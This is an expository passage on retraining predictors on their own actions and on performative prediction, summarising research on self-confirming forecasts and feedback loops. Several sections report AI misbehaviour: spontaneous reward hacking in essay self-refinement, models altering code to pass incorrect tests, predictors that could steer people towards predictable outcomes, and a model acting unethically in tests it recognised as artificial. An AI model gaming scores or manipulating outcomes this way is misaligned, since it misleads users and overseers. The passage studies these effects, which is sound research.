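One option they mention, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to choose the frame that best predicts or explains what happens. We can predict the network's answer to a factual question from its training data and the prompt alone. To predict what the bookshop system will do after its main supplier closes, it helps to include the ordering program and assume the system is trying to sell books. If we want to know who can change the goal, we have to include the owner, or the developer if training has built the goal into the network.

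## How retraining a predictor on its own actions changes it

The bookshop program added each day's sales to the predictor's next query, but the network never changed. A developer could go further by conditioning the network on success, letting it act, recording its actions and their outcomes, retraining it on those records, and repeating the process.

Douglas and colleagues propose this retraining loop to fix two faults of conditioned predictors. The first is incoherence, where the predictor expects its later choices to resemble those in the original records, and the second is self-delusion, where it treats its own actions as evidence about hidden facts. Both faults arise because the predictor was trained on records of other people's actions, and those records influence it less as its own attempts replace them.

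### The card game, round by round

In the three-card game, random players win 37.5% of the time. A predictor trained on their games and conditioned on a win opens with a diamond only one third of the time and wins two thirds of its games. Suppose it plays 900 games. It opens with a diamond in 300 and wins them all, because it always plays two more diamonds. It opens with a heart in the other 600 and wins half. Half of its 600 wins therefore began with a diamond, so if it is retrained on these games and again conditioned on a win, it opens with a diamond half the time.

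| Times conditioned on a win | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random players) | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| 5 | 8/9 | 17/18 |

The first round of retraining makes the opening worse, because it evaluates a first diamond by how random players continued. But it also corrects the later moves, so the second round can evaluate the opening by how the model itself continues. Opening with a diamond now wins twice as often as opening with a heart, and each further round doubles the odds that the model opens with a diamond.

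Longer sequences take more rounds. If the game required ten diamonds, the first round would leave the odds of a diamond opening at 1 to 256, and it would take eight more rounds to make them even. There is also a 46% chance that nobody would play ten diamonds in 800 games by random players. Every recorded win would then begin with a heart, and a predictor fitted by counting would give the diamond opening a probability of zero, which further rounds could not raise.

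### What the theorems guarantee

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated conditioning converges to an optimal policy when the task has finitely many situations, actions and steps, and success is a yes-or-no event that depends on the final situation and action. They also assume that the original predictor gives every action a nonzero probability in every situation. This last assumption fails in the ten-diamond example.

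The proof starts with the last step of the task. Each round of retraining multiplies the odds between two actions by the ratio of their chances of success. If one action succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, the odds in favour of the first grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, or by a factor of about 6 over ten rounds. Once the last step is close to optimal, the same argument applies to the step before it, and so on back to the first. The theorem also assumes that the network fits the new records perfectly in each round, which no real network does.

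"Optimal" here means having the highest chance of success. Karwowski and Douglas also state that each round improves the average reward, but their proof covers only the probability of success. The two can differ when luck is involved, as they do for the courier who chose between an unreliable ferry and a steady toll road. Conditioning once on an accepted parcel puts the courier on the ferry 67% of the time, conditioning twice makes it 80%, and further rounds bring it closer to 100%. More customers accept their parcels, but the average delay rises from 6 minutes to 7, then 7.8, and eventually 9. Retraining therefore makes a badly chosen success event more harmful.

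With deterministic dynamics, retraining does raise average reward, and Karwowski and Douglas prove that it is equivalent to two other procedures. One is to scale up the reward instead of retraining. Conditioning the original predictor once, with every reward multiplied by n, gives the same policy as n rounds of retraining.

The other is to fold the conditioned policy into the reward by adding the logarithm of each action's new probability. In the example with three routes, conditioning the predictor once gave the bridge, the park and the market probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding their logarithms to the original rewards of 0, −1 and −2 gives −0.41, −2.41 and −4.41. The gaps between the routes have doubled, so conditioning the original predictor on the new rewards has the same effect as conditioning it on twice the old ones. In longer tasks, folding also spreads a reward that comes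 only at the end over the earlier steps.

When chance affects the dynamics, retraining and folding still agree with each other, but scaling the reward gives a different policy. The difference is only 0.2 percentage points in Karwowski and Douglas's example, but it is large for the ferry. Conditioning twice gives a policy that chooses the ferry 80% of the time, while doubling the rewards gives one that chooses it 98% of the time. Each round of retraining involves a new random crossing, so a ferry that is on time one day in ten has to be on time twice. Doubling the reward makes the penalty for lateness harsher but still requires only one on-time crossing.

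### Paying in training or in use

The equivalence gives a rough way to compare retraining a predictor with keeping the best of several samples from the original. Karwowski and Douglas suggest that each extra round of retraining has the same effect as drawing a fixed number of extra samples.

This is roughly true for the three routes. After one, two, three and four rounds, the retrained courier takes the bridge 66.5%, 86.7%, 95.0% and 98.2% of the time. To match these figures, a program would have to draw about 3, 5, 7 and 10 routes from the original predictor and keep the fastest. The match is approximate because keeping the best of several samples doesn't produce exactly the same distribution as scaling the reward.

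Choosing among samples requires a way to score them before acting, such as a program that checks a proof, whereas retraining requires only the outcomes of past actions. But some of those actions will fail, and somebody has to bear the consequences. For example, a courier company would have to deliver many parcels late before its predictor learned to avoid the market.

### The padlock and tic-tac-toe experiments

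Retraining removes self-delusion more directly than it removes incoherence. In the puzzle with a prize and a frog, a model that copies the expert finds the prize half the time but predicts success every time. If we retrain it on records of its own attempts, half of which succeed, it learns to predict success half the time. It doesn't need to be told where the prize was. But the records must include the failures, because the successful attempts alone would look just like the expert's, and a model retrained on them would still predict success every time.

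Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that had 15 switches. The first ten positions of the code were always the same, while the last five changed from game to game. The training data came from experts who knew the whole code and set every switch correctly on the first try. A small transformer trained on these games could learn the ten fixed positions but had no way of knowing the other five. It then played the game, and the researchers fine-tuned it on its own attempts, labelling the unsuccessful ones as failures.

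Delusion, measured as the KL divergence between the model's forecast of whether the lock would open and the true probabilities, fell from 1.386 to 0.177. A model that was certain the lock would open when the true chance was one in four would score 1.386.

The model's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, as we should expect if retraining corrects a false belief without supplying the missing knowledge. The researchers had reasoned that a model whose predictions reflected its ignorance would try more combinations, but any such effect was small. Nearly all of the skill came from the expert games, since a model trained for the same total number of steps only on random play opened the lock just 0.05% of the time.

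The researchers tested incoherence by retraining the tic-tac-toe network described earlier. They conditioned it on victory, recorded 10,000 of its games, fine-tuned it on those games, and then did the same again. The table gives averages over four repetitions, scored as before. Incoherence here is the KL divergence between the network's move distributions with and without conditioning on victory.

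| | Score moving first, no condition | Score moving first, conditioned on victory | Incoherence moving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.5725 | 0.7125 | 4.48 |
| After one round | 0.7250 | 0.8225 | 4.05 |
| After two rounds | 0.7675 | 0.8325 | 4.63 |

Play improved in both rounds, although the second added only 0.01 to the conditioned score. Incoherence fell in the first round, then rose in the second to above its starting level. This is consistent with Douglas and colleagues' theory, which predicts that incoherence disappears only in the limit. Even in the card game, incoherence can rise as play improves. Under the later definition with δ = 1, it is 0.23 after one round, 0.06 after two and zero after three, then rises to 0.04 after four and 0.13 after five, because the policy by then chooses diamonds more often than it would under that definition's standard.

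After one round of retraining, the network played about as well without a condition as it had before when conditioned on winning. Retraining had built the condition into the network, as amortised inference should. But the effect was limited to the situations it had practised. The network always moved first in the recorded games, and its unconditioned score when moving second fell slightly, from 0.33 to 0.32.

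The experiment shows that the loop improves play in a small game, but it can't isolate how much of the improvement comes from removing incoherence, partly because it didn't include a comparison network given the same amount of extra training on other games.

### Retraining without selection

These improvements depend on selecting for success, either by discarding failures or by labelling outcomes and conditioning on the good ones. If a model retrains on everything it writes without doing either, a perfect fit leaves its probabilities unchanged.

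A model retrained on a finite sample of its own answers can lose the rare ones. An answer with a probability of one in 1,000 is missing from a sample of 1,000 answers 37% of the time, and when it is missing, a model fitted to that sample by counting will never produce it again. *No Model Required* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which the variety of a language model's output fell in proportion to the share of generated text in its training data. It also cites a proof that a constant share of real data is enough for the retraining to converge.

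In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found that language models' traits mostly persisted or faded when each generation was trained on the previous generation's answers. They gave the models one of seven traits, such as flattery or superstitious optimism, and started each generation again from the initial model. In a version where the models wrote documents instead of answers, the trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs.

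The exceptions were fragile. With 24 initial examples of superstitious optimism, the trait grew in two runs, but with 26 it almost disappeared by the sixth generation. Ten attempts to reproduce a run in which it had grown failed when the random seeds were changed. When the trait grew, it also tended to ruin the writing, and one model ended up producing little except lucky emojis.

Roe and colleagues got a different result with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. They always marked the latest model's answers as preferred and the initial model's as rejected, and each round continued training the model from the previous round. The traits grew across a wide range of settings, while the text often remained coherent. Restarting from the initial model each round mostly stopped the growth.

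This procedure selects for difference from the original model, not for success, because real-world outcomes played no part in determining which answers counted as better. It plausibly represents a company that keeps updating a chatbot for users who always prefer the newest version. The experiments used small datasets and single-turn conversations, so they are weak evidence about full-scale training.

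### Retraining with selection

People often select a model's outputs without meaning to train anything. Image generators commonly offer four pictures, the user picks one, and the chosen picture goes online, where it may become training data. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse this loop. They assume that a user picks picture x with probability proportional to exp(r(x)), where r measures how much people like it. As the number of pictures on offer grows, the next model approaches

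p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x) × exp(r(x))

This is the formula for conditioning on the success variable. Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds of retraining are therefore equivalent to reward fine-tuning with a KL penalty of strength 1/t. Each new model only learns to predict the pictures people kept, so nobody has to write down a reward or train a model to maximise it.

If retraining continues on selected pictures alone, the model provably converges to the original model restricted to its best-liked outputs. The gain in each round depends on how much the outputs differ in appeal, so progress slows as those differences shrink. With only four pictures to choose from, selection is weaker, and no picture can become more than four times as probable in one round.

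Mixing in real data limits the drift. If users choose among four pictures and fewer than a quarter of the training examples are generated, the model's KL divergence from the real data stays below a fixed bound, and people still like its pictures more on average than the ones it made at the start.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on small images in ten categories. When they selected for pictures that a classifier recognised as aeroplanes, the model ended up producing almost nothing else. When they selected for pictures that the classifier was confident about, whatever the category, the model's output became increasingly uneven across categories because the classifier found some easier than others. Adding real images kept the categories about equal. But *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data didn't protect a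 model from people who deliberately selected misleading images.

Language model developers use the same loop on purpose. They usually generate several attempts, filter them and fine-tune the model on the ones that remain, according to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of such methods. One well-known version, STaR, keeps the reasoning that led to a correct final answer.

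*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports an experiment that included one round of this retraining. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters attempted Countdown puzzles, in which the solver combines a few given numbers to make a target number. It solved 78.7% of the puzzles at least once in 16 attempts. After fine-tuning on its own correct answers, it solved 55.2% on the first attempt. Reinforcement learning, which repeats the cycle of attempting and training many times, brought the same model to 91%.

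Fine-tuning on correct answers from GPT-4o gave 61.7%. Fine-tuning on the model's own data did better only when the model first revised its answers, which gave 63.0%, or when the answers came from the version already trained by reinforcement learning, which gave about 88%. The paper's conclusion that a model learns better from its own data than from other models' answers therefore doesn't hold for the simplest form of training on its own data.

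Reinforcement learning also uses the model's wrong answers. *SRFT* (2025) considers training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and splits the objective into two parts. The first part raises the probability of the model's correct answers, much as fine-tuning on filtered answers does, and the second lowers the probability of the wrong ones. *SRFT* also reports that the model's answers quickly become less varied during this training.

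The quality of the filter limits how well the loop can work. *No Model Required* cites a proof that a model selected by an imperfect checker converges in the long run to the checker's biases, and the survey warns that biases may grow when a model judges its own work.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies an extreme case, in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to its own answer. When b = 1, putting this reward into the formula for reward fine-tuning squares the probability of every answer before rescaling. Training on this reward therefore builds a form of power sampling into the network, with the same weakness when the most probable answer is wrong.

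### Whether the result is still the pretrained predictor

A pretrained predictor, by definition, hasn't trained on the success of its own actions, so the first round of selection already turns it into something else. How much of the original remains depends on the number of rounds. With deterministic dynamics, the probability of a trajectory after n rounds is proportional to

p(τ) × exp(n × R(τ))

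where p is still the pretrained predictor. Suppose people chose a common action 1,000 times as often as a better one that succeeds twice as often. After ten rounds, the better action is slightly more probable. In the limit, the original predictor determines only which trajectories were possible at all and how to divide the probability among those that tie for best.

Researchers disagree about whether real training stays within these limits. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that it doesn't, because training on simple tasks the model can already solve lets it build complex solutions it couldn't reach before. The paper also presents the opposing argument, that a model that never produces a correct solution gets no reward to learn from. The formula allows the gain the paper describes as long as the complex solution had some probability to begin with, as in the earlier example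 of a solution that depended on five rare decisions.

The retrained network is still a predictor in one sense, since it assigns probabilities to what comes next, but it now predicts its own behaviour instead of the original players'. After four rounds of the card game, it assigns an 80% probability to a diamond as the first card, although the original players, who chose at random, led with a diamond half the time. Its average log loss on their first cards rises from 0.69 to 0.92. Retraining reduces incoherence by making the network more accurate about its own play, though it becomes less accurate about theirs.

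The retrained network is also closer to an agent, because past outcomes now determine which actions it favours even without a condition. That may be only a habit, like that of the tic-tac-toe player who looked up every move in a table. If the rules of the card game changed so that three diamonds lost, the retrained network would keep playing diamonds. But if the retraining loop were still running, the new records would contain no wins that began with a diamond, and the next round of retraining would switch the network entirely to hearts. The system made up of the network and the program that records, selects and retrains therefore responds to outcomes, even if the network alone doesn't.

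Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers who want to limit a model's abilities could keep the two faults by choosing training data that leaves its predictions wrong about what it can control or which long plans it could carry out. But anyone who could run the model, record how its attempts turned out and fine-tune it on the results could start to remove these limits.

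## What happens when predictions change what they predict

A predictor's outputs can change the events it predicts, because people read forecasts and act on them. This can't happen during pretraining on old text, which was written before the network predicts it. After deployment, several different forecasts of the same event might each prove accurate if published. Whether the predictor is an agent then depends on how it arrives at one of those forecasts rather than another.

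### Self-confirming forecasts

Suppose a newspaper publishes the chance of a bank run, in which customers rush to withdraw their money. If the forecast is 5%, most readers stay calm, and a run follows 5% of the time. If the forecast is 50%, many withdraw their money just in case, and a run follows half the time. Both forecasts are self-confirming, because publishing either one makes it accurate.

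Using natural logarithms, the average log loss is about 0.20 nats for the 5% forecast and 0.69 nats for the 50% forecast. A system that worked out the effect of publishing each forecast and picked the one with the lowest resulting loss would therefore choose 5%. It would be an agent in the narrow sense that it selects its output because of what the output leads to, in this case a more predictable world.

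The bank's customers benefit here, but only by luck. If the two self-confirming forecasts were 50% and 99%, the same system would publish 99% because its loss is lower, at 0.06, and this would cause a run almost every time.

A system fitted to past data has no such pressure. Suppose the newspaper has always published 50%, and runs followed half the time. Training scores each possible forecast against these records, which don't change with the forecast. On them, 50% has a loss of 0.69 and 5% has a loss of 1.52, so training leaves the forecast at 50%. Publishing 5% would have calmed readers and lowered the loss, but the records contain no evidence of this.

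### An argument its author withdrew

*Predictors as Agents*, a blog post by a writer using the name interstice, originally argued that ordinary predictors would choose among self-confirming forecasts. Its example is a system trained to predict a video feed from an AI laboratory whose staff consult its predictions. Bob suspects that his colleague Alice is plotting against him, so he checks its prediction. If the system predicts that Alice will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he tries to make peace, and she supports him.

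According to the post, a powerful enough predictor would learn that its outputs had these effects and give whichever prediction was easier to get right. In the extreme case, it might find a speech that made everyone who heard it behave in a very predictable and disastrous way.

The author later added a retraction at the top. Suppose a generative model predicts the denunciation 70% of the time and the reconciliation 30% of the time, and each prediction comes true when Bob reads it. The new data then has the same 70/30 split as the model. Moving the model to an even split would raise its loss on the choice between the two outcomes from 0.61 to 0.69. Training therefore doesn't push the model toward reconciliations, even if they are much easier to predict in detail, and can only improve its description of each outcome.

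This is the same result as retraining without selection, which leaves a perfectly fitted model unchanged. Interstice still expects some drift, probably towards the more common outcome, and expects outcomes that are simpler for the model to learn to gain weight. A predictor could therefore push people towards some futures without searching for them. The retraction doesn't apply to a system that compares the consequences of its possible outputs, as the first bank forecaster did.

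### Stability and optimality

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues formalize this distinction in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences its own target. For example, a lender that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ be a model's parameters, D(θ) the distribution of data that results from deploying it, and ℓ its loss. A model θ* is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data it produces:

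θ* minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ*)

It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the other model would produce:

θ* minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

To test for stability, we compare models on fixed data, while for optimality the data changes with each model. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes stability as predicting well in hindsight and optimality as counterfactual. Perdomo and colleagues note that D(θ) results from an intervention, in the sense of do(a), so finding the optimal model requires knowing what deploying a different one would have caused.

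The main example in "Performative Prediction" is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version, the chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5). The stable forecast is 0.75, because publishing it makes the chance of heads 0.75. Under squared error, the optimal forecast is about 0.83, although the chance of heads is then only about 0.77. This forecast is further from the actual chance of heads, but it makes the coin more predictable, and the average loss falls from 0.188 to 0.183.

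Repeated retraining moves the forecast toward the stable value, 75%. If the first forecast is 50%, the coin comes up heads 70% of the time, so the second forecast is 70%. The next three are 74%, 74.8% and 74.96%. Each round closes four fifths of the remaining gap.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the loss is smooth and strongly curved and the data responds weakly enough to changes in the model. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose a regulator rescues a bank if the forecast probability of its failure is 50% or more, and otherwise lets it fail. No forecast is stable under this rule. If the model forecasts failure, the regulator rescues the bank, so the retrained model forecasts safety. The bank then fails, and the next model forecasts failure again.

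They also show that stable and optimal models are close together when predictions have little influence. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which retraining converges to the only stable model, even though that model has the highest possible loss. A system that reliably minimised its loss after deployment would not stay there, so retraining does not reliably minimise that loss.

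Later work has made stability easier to reach. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of algorithms that learn continuously reaches a generalised form of stability, with no assumptions about how people respond. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, treats stability mainly as a substitute for optimality, because a company deploying a model usually wants optimality. Anyone worried about predictors that steer people would rank stability above optimality.

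A predictor's accuracy doesn't show which kind it is. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape the data even though no efficient test can distinguish their predictions from the real outcomes. The newspaper's 5% and 50% forecasts would both pass such a test.

### Scoring rules and honest forecasts

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. This guarantee assumes that the report doesn't affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study forecasts that do affect the outcome.

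They also use a bank run. If the published forecast is p, the chance of a run is

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-confirming. We can calculate the log loss for these and for two other forecasts.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8.7% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
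| 97% | 93.6% | 0.25 |

A forecaster who cared only about this score would publish about 97%. The forecast would overstate the danger and also create most of it.

With retraining, by contrast, the first forecast determines whether the bank is safe. A first forecast of 50% leads to bank runs 47.6% of the time, so repeated retraining lowers the forecast to 10%. A first forecast of 70% leads to runs 71.8% of the time, so the forecast rises to 90%. The loss does not affect which of these two results occurs.

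Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring forecast is almost never self-confirming, under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts. Near a self-confirming forecast, the penalty for misreporting grows with the square of the error, while the benefit of nudging the world towards a more predictable state grows in direct proportion to the error. For small errors the benefit is usually larger than the penalty, so some misreporting nearly always raises the score.

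With only two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as we like, provided we know a limit on how much the forecast can influence the outcome. But the stakes must then vary enormously. A forecaster might earn millions for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. Even then, the forecaster would favour either the highest or the lowest of the self-confirming forecasts. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, so this remedy won't work for a language model choosing among thousands of possible next words.

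In simulations with five outcomes and the squared-error score, the straight-line distance between the best report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. The simulations used 948 randomly generated linear responses, so they give only a rough idea of how large the problem would be elsewhere.

Oesterheld and colleagues recommend holding the outcome probabilities fixed while choosing the forecast, as retraining does. This removes the incentive to prefer one self-confirming forecast over another, but it doesn't guarantee a good forecast, as the example of the forecast that climbs to 90% shows.

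### Training procedures that create the pressure

A developer can add the missing preference for predictable outcomes without changing the loss. Suppose two towns have their own banks and their own forecasting models, one stuck at 5% and the other at 50%. Both models are accurate, but the 50% model has the higher loss. If a developer compares their losses after a year and replaces the 50% model with a copy of the 5% model, both towns end up with the 5% forecast. The developer has selected for a more predictable world, even though neither model searched for one.

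In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this effect in very small systems. In one test, a model had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict at the next step. Models trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to use this effect. Models trained with population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, often did. Larger populations and more frequent copying made this behavior more likely.

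A second test used a game in which cooperating lowered the immediate reward by half a point but raised the next reward by a whole point. The learners were supposed to consider only the immediate reward and therefore never cooperate. Population-based training again often produced learners that cooperated.

A simple form of Q-learning that had no population and optimized only immediate reward also sometimes cooperated, doing so 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner couldn't see its previous action, but it usually repeated it, so most of its cooperative moves followed earlier cooperation and collected the extra point. It therefore credited the current action with a reward that the previous one had earned. As in self-delusion, an action served as evidence about a hidden fact, and here the mistake made the learner act as if it valued later rewards.

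Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed readers' interests and determined which readers came back. With population-based training, the recommender predicted more accurately and changed its readers faster. The extra change appeared only in models more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit their effect on readers. The simulation made readers change by design, so we can learn about the training methods from it but little about real readers.

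The proposed remedy rotates the learners among copies of the environment, so that each faces conditions another learner created. It worked well in the two small tests but not in the recommender. It also couldn't help with the bank forecasts, because each forecast affects the event it is scored on.

These experiments date from 2020, when the concern was that developers might introduce the pressure by accident. Researchers have since developed methods intended to reach performative optimality, and *From Fairness to Infinity* reports that this is now possible when models learn from batches of data. Reinforcement learning over several steps also rewards a system for changing its later inputs, usually because its developers want it to change them.

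### Loops within one deployment

A model's outputs can affect its later inputs without any retraining. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one language model act as both an author who revised college application essays and a judge who scored them and suggested changes. They ran five rounds of revision on 23 essays written by people. Human readers scored every version using the same criteria, without seeing the earlier ones.

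With GPT-3.5 as both author and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only qualities that both the judge and the human raters kept rating higher. A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the preceding dialogue, gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from the loop and not simply from using a model as a judge.

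The effect also depended on the two roles seeing the same history. When one saw three earlier versions and the other saw one, the gap between the judge and the human readers was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that the shared history leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same way. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, where the scores from human readers were still rising at the end.

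They also describe a separate experiment from the same year, in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to get more engagement and the tweets became more toxic. The toxicity was a side effect of pursuing engagement, whereas the essays got worse by the standard the model was supposed to meet.

The problem persists in more capable models. *COBALT* (2026) gave models programming tasks with some incorrect tests, and found that even the latest models often changed their code to satisfy the wrong feedback. Adding such cases to training helped only partly. All these models were post-trained, so the experiments don't establish what a pretrained predictor would do. They show, however, that a loop can optimise for a score while the network's parameters stay fixed.

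### Closing the gap between action and perception

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue in *Predictive Minds* that language models already resemble active inference agents, which act to make their preferred predictions come true. On their account, every output is a small action. People publish it, follow its advice or feed it to other software, and some of the effects later appear in the text that trains new models. The models mostly lack a fast way to perceive those effects, since new generations were, by the paper's estimate at the time, about a year apart.

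They describe three ways to tighten the link. A model's published text could enter its successor's training data, developers could fine-tune a model on its conversations with users, or a model could learn continuously from each response. They predict that a tighter link would make models more agentic and lead them to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody intended this. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Kulveit said that "the pure predictive state is unstable".

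The retraction of *Predictors as Agents* is a good reason to doubt that predictors generally learn to make their forecasts come true. A predictor retrained on the results of its own forecasts can remove its errors by changing the forecasts, and training doesn't push it to change the world instead. In active inference, some predictions, called fixed priors, never update. A person's brain keeps predicting a normal body temperature, so when the temperature drops, the error can only be removed by warming up, for example by putting on a coat. Filan suggested that pretraining has no equivalent. Kulveit largely agreed, but he thought later training might make some of a model's beliefs fixed, such as what a helpful assistant would say. Filan doubted that these beliefs were very deep, since further fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training for under $100.

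Filan also pointed out that a language model already perceives its actions, because each word it generates becomes part of its next input. Kulveit accepted that this closes the loop between action and perception while the model runs. But the model's parameters come mostly from training without such a loop, which he thinks makes it hard for the model to learn what its actions cause.

Their prediction about self-knowledge is more convincing. They compare a pretrained model to someone watching footage from dozens of security cameras and trying to work out which person on the screens is them. The quickest way to find out is to wave a hand. A model whose outputs reappear in its data could likewise reduce its loss by recognising them, even if it had no preferences about the world. Kulveit mentioned a weak version that already happens, in which other companies' models call themselves ChatGPT because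 so much online text about language models is about ChatGPT.

### Predictors that predict themselves

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a post from July 2026, proposes definitions of actions and goals that don't rely on rewards or preferences. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it, such as "I grab that glass of water". A goal is a belief that the predictor considers probable and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" isn't a goal, because the sun will rise whatever the predictor does.

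The post uses this idea to explain why Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes behaved unethically in tests it had recognised as artificial. A model with stable preferences should behave consistently, whereas a predictor might continue the story that best fits the scene. This explanation is plausible, but a post-trained model could also behave badly in a test because it believes its actions have no real consequences.

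The definition of a goal seems too broad. When the newspaper publishes 5%, "there will be no run" is probable and depends on the forecast, so it counts as a goal. But a forecaster fitted to past data would have settled on 50% just as readily. The post acknowledges that it lacks a full mathematical model and doesn't yet account for long-term goals that seem unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal.

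More formal work starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and searches through possible plans for the most reward. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) replace most of this search with predictions of the agent's own future actions. Their agent, Self-AIXI, estimates the reward that would follow each available action if it then behaved as predicted, and takes the action with the highest estimate. They prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI. A conditioned predictor, by contrast, evaluates an opening move by how the recorded players would have continued.

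*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people plan in much the same way, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will eventually follow. Self-AIXI predicts its own later actions, but it is an agent because it also has a reward and a step that maximises it.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends self-prediction to situations with several agents. Each agent treats itself as part of the world it predicts, so its own actions can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting always scores higher if the second player's choice is independent, but if the second player is an exact copy, cooperating is evidence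 that the copy will cooperate too, so it yields 3 points instead of 1. Cooperating has a higher expected score than defecting whenever the two choices match more than about 71% of the time.

This reasoning resembles self-delusion, in which a model opened a box at random and then predicted with certainty that the box held the prize. Here, though, the correlation is real, because two copies running the same program tend to make the same choice.

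Meulemans and colleagues guarantee accurate predictions only if the agent's hypotheses include the true description of the world and of itself, a condition called a grain of truth. An agent that met this condition in the box puzzle could learn that its own choices were uninformed. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that their theory is a useful model of current AI agents, which also predict actions and observations together. But pretraining text records other people's actions, so a network may learn little about what its own actions reveal until its training data includes its own attempts.
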